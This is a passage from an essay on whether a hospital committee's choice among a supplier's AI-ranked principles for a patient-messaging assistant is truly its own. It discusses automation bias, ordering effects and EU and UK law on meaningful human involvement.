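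Someone might object that people can own a choice without having had a view beforehand. A member who has never thought about interpreters could read a principle about them, understand the reasons for it and be persuaded. Her choice would be just as much her own even though a machine suggested the idea. Deciding first is therefore a safeguard and useful evidence of independence, but not a requirement.

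Warnings are a weaker safeguard. Teaching people about automation bias did not help them notice problems that a machine had failed to flag. Practice with actual failures is more promising. The EDPS cites research in which it reduced automation bias. Some X-ray screening systems insert fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tell operators whether they caught the threat. Practice lists with planted bad principles could train a committee similarly, provided somebody told the members afterwards what they had missed.

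### Looking behind the list

Access to the 990 rejected candidates guards against a list that leaves out what matters most. At ten seconds each, one person could read them all in two hours and 45 minutes, and five members could divide them up and finish in 33 minutes.

If the software had drafted 100,000 candidates, the members would need a sample. Suppose one candidate in 20 mentions urgency. A random sample of 50 would have a

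1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

chance of including at least one. A much rarer idea could easily escape them, and they could search for it by keyword only if they had already thought of it.

Committee members also need to know what raises a principle's score, such as popularity with staff. But a polished explanation may make them trust the ranking too much. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with advice from a machine. Wrong advice that came with a simple explanation made their choices significantly less accurate. The committee may find the rejected principles more useful than the supplier's account of why the software rejected them.

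Trials on concrete cases help show how the assistant will apply a principle. The main objection is that a trial reveals only the problems in the cases it includes, so the hospital should ask interpreters and patients to supply some of the cases. They should also help judge the results, in case the members all overlook the same problem.

### Reasons and time

Asking members for reasons in their own terms guards against moral deference. A member could explain why she prefers the principle to its closest alternative and what fact would change her mind, rather than citing the score. Members can have different reasons, as long as each has some.

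People can invent reasons after they have decided, and a chatbot can write convincing ones for them. Their impression of how hard they thought isn't a reliable check either. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered the extra questions did not rate their own critical thinking significantly higher than people who did not. A better test is whether people can apply their reasons to a new case without asking the chatbot.

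An official duty to review achieves little if reviewers don't have time to do it carefully. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many did not check them properly.

More time doesn't guarantee more thought. In the meal experiment, a 30-second wait seemed to work about as well as the other forcing functions, but participants couldn't see the advice during it. Ten minutes of thinking before the committee opens the list may therefore help more than an extra hour of studying the ranking. Delay can also harm patients stuck in a backlog that a good assistant would have cleared. The hospital should spend more time on a principle that affects urgent care than on one about how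 the assistant greets people.

### Power to revise

No trial can cover every message or every change the supplier makes to the assistant. If the committee can revise its principle, it can respond to harms nobody could have foreseen.

However, members who know they can fix a principle later may approve it carelessly now, and any mistakes will harm the first patients. The power to fix a principle is also useless without information about the assistant's decisions. Checking a sample of them would provide some, but the EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and can miss groups whose cases nobody reviews. A hospital should therefore check a larger share of the messages that need an interpreter than of the rest.

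Not all seven conditions are essential. An experienced nurse might see at once how a principle would affect urgent patients, and her choice could be her own without a trial, a written draft or a second meeting. She would still need to have the power to act on her judgement and to act on reasons she understood. Trials, time and access to the rejected candidates matter because most people can't acquire that understanding without them.

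### The order test

Changing only the order of a list of principles is one way to find out whether people choose for reasons or by rank. Suppose a supplier sends the same ten principles to 200 hospital committees. A randomly chosen 100 see the speed principle first, and the others see it fifth. In the first group 60% choose it, compared with 25% in the second.

Each committee saw an order chosen at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Position alone therefore moved the result by about 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. With only 20 committees in each group, the margin would have been about 29 points, and the supplier would have learned little about the size of the effect.

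The result doesn't identify the committees that position swayed. If no committee avoids a principle because it comes first, we can divide them as follows:

- 25% would choose speed in either position.
- 40% would choose it in neither.
- 35% would choose it only when it came first.

About 58% (35 ÷ 60) of the committees that chose speed when it came first would have chosen something else if it had come fifth. The share would be higher if some committees distrust whatever comes first.

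So if all we know about a committee is that it chose speed from the top of the list, position probably made the difference. But if we blamed every such committee for following the ranking, we could be wrong about 42 in every 100, and we couldn't tell them from the others by their votes. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias in court. They think expert testimony about the conditions of the review is more practical, and suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

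A committee swayed by a principle's position may have done nothing wrong if it thought two principles equally good. A supplier that found no effect of position still could not conclude that the committees had chosen well, because they might all have followed the scores.

Repeated tests could reveal more about a single committee. Suppose it chooses one item from each of 20 lists of ten, each in random order. If it ignores position, it should choose the top item about twice. The chance of it doing so eight or more times is only about 0.04%, so eight would be strong evidence of a habit of favoring the top item, though not proof that the habit determined any particular vote. A committee that chooses principles once a year would need 20 years to produce this evidence, unless the hospital used practice lists.

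Meanwhile, the hospital could give each member the list in a different order. Members would be just as inclined to favour the top item, but no single principle would get all the benefit of being listed first.

### Legal tests of human involvement

Lawmakers face a similar problem when a person signs off on a machine's decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends.

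The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use the scores. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

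By analogy with loan decisions, if a committee almost always adopts the top-ranked principle, the ranking is the real decision. This reasoning makes sense for protecting loan applicants, who need somebody they can challenge. It works less well as a test of moral responsibility, because frequent agreement doesn't prove that the committee is rubber-stamping the ranking.

Regulators enforce Article 22. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch privacy authority fined Uber in August for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review. The case concerned practices between 2018 and 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

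Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 for singling out one bias when others, such as algorithm aversion, also affect oversight. Article 14 also places the duty on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and often depends on things the provider can't control, such as workload. A provider might comply by adding a warning to the instructions, which may not change anybody's behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on how people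 work with AI. They also argue that an organisation could comply with the AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22 if its staff relied decisively on the machine's output.

The EDPS paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz, Baum and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. These resemble the conditions that make a selection the chooser's own, but the paper offers no legal interpretation and concentrates on people who oversee a system while it is running.

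Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, explains in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that reviewers should have the authority to change the result, understand the system and consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. They should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. The guidance is still not final, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

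The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* also describes a manager who was trained to review every job applicant on a ranked list, but who concentrated on those the software had marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO says the manager rubber-stamped those rejections. A recruiter who reads every applicant's answers and score, and can also consult their CVs, is meaningfully involved. A committee that studies the top three principles and skims the other seven is more like the manager.

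None of these rules clearly governs the choice of an AI's principles. Article 22 and its British replacement concern decisions about particular people, and the committee votes before any patient writes in. If the hospital's assistant counts as high-risk, Article 14 would require that people be able to oversee it, but would not regulate how the committee chose from the supplier's list.

Guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) helps to show what a vote on a principle can achieve. The ICO does not count merely designing an automated system as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. But if a business decides which payment cards to accept and a machine applies that rule, the ICO treats the decision as the human's.

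The assistant only has to apply "Answer messages in the order they arrive", as with the rule about cards, but to follow "Serve more patients per hour" it has to evaluate each message and estimate how long it will take. On this reasoning, the committee's vote for speed would not count as human involvement in the decision to put a patient's message last, even if the members had debated the principle for a month. That seems right for the law, since the patient needs someone who can look at her case. But the members can still be morally responsible for adopting a principle that endangered her.

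### Two committees

Suppose the first hospital's committee had an afternoon to decide and adopted the speed principle only because of its score. Suppose also that a second hospital's committee receives the same ranked shortlist.

| Condition | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the list | Could change or reject it, but did neither | Struck out the top principle and wrote a replacement |
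| Earlier view | None | Each member drafted a principle before opening the list |
| Access | Saw ten candidates | Read all 1,000, but the supplier kept the formula secret |
| Trial | None | Tried the principles on 200 old messages, 30 of them urgent and in broken English |
| Reasons | "It had the highest score" | "People in danger can't wait until it suits us" |
| Time | One afternoon | Three meetings |
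| Revision | Could revise, but saw no results | Reviews a sample of messages every month |

The first committee fully satisfied one condition and had time to do more than it did. Its members contributed little to the principle, so the choice of speed over urgency was hardly theirs. They were still responsible for choosing carelessly, because they could have asked for the other candidates or tried the principle on old messages. If the hospital had forbidden changes and allowed three minutes for the vote, its managers would bear much of the blame for this carelessness.

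In the second committee's trial, the speed principle put 11 of the 30 urgent messages near the end of the queue. The members replaced that principle with "Answer patients in danger first, then those who have waited longest". They never learned how the formula worked, but this matters less because they had read everything it rejected.

The second committee's choice would still have been its own if the trial had gone well and the members had adopted the top principle, speed, for their own reasons. A committee that always strikes out the top item lets the ranking determine its vote as much as one that always accepts it. The second committee also became an author when it wrote the replacement. If it had found the same sentence in seventh place and adopted it unchanged, it would have been only a selector, but its claim to the choice would have been just as good.

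The second committee also has more to answer for. Suppose a patient who is in pain but not in danger waits three days because others had waited longer. The members can't say the software made that choice, because they discussed patients like her and decided those patients could wait. Their decision may have been right, but they owe her their reasons.

Suppose another patient describes a heart attack with a phrase that did not appear in any of the trial messages, and the assistant does not recognise the danger. The members have a good excuse for that harm. They would lose that excuse if the phrase turned up in the next month's sample and they did nothing.
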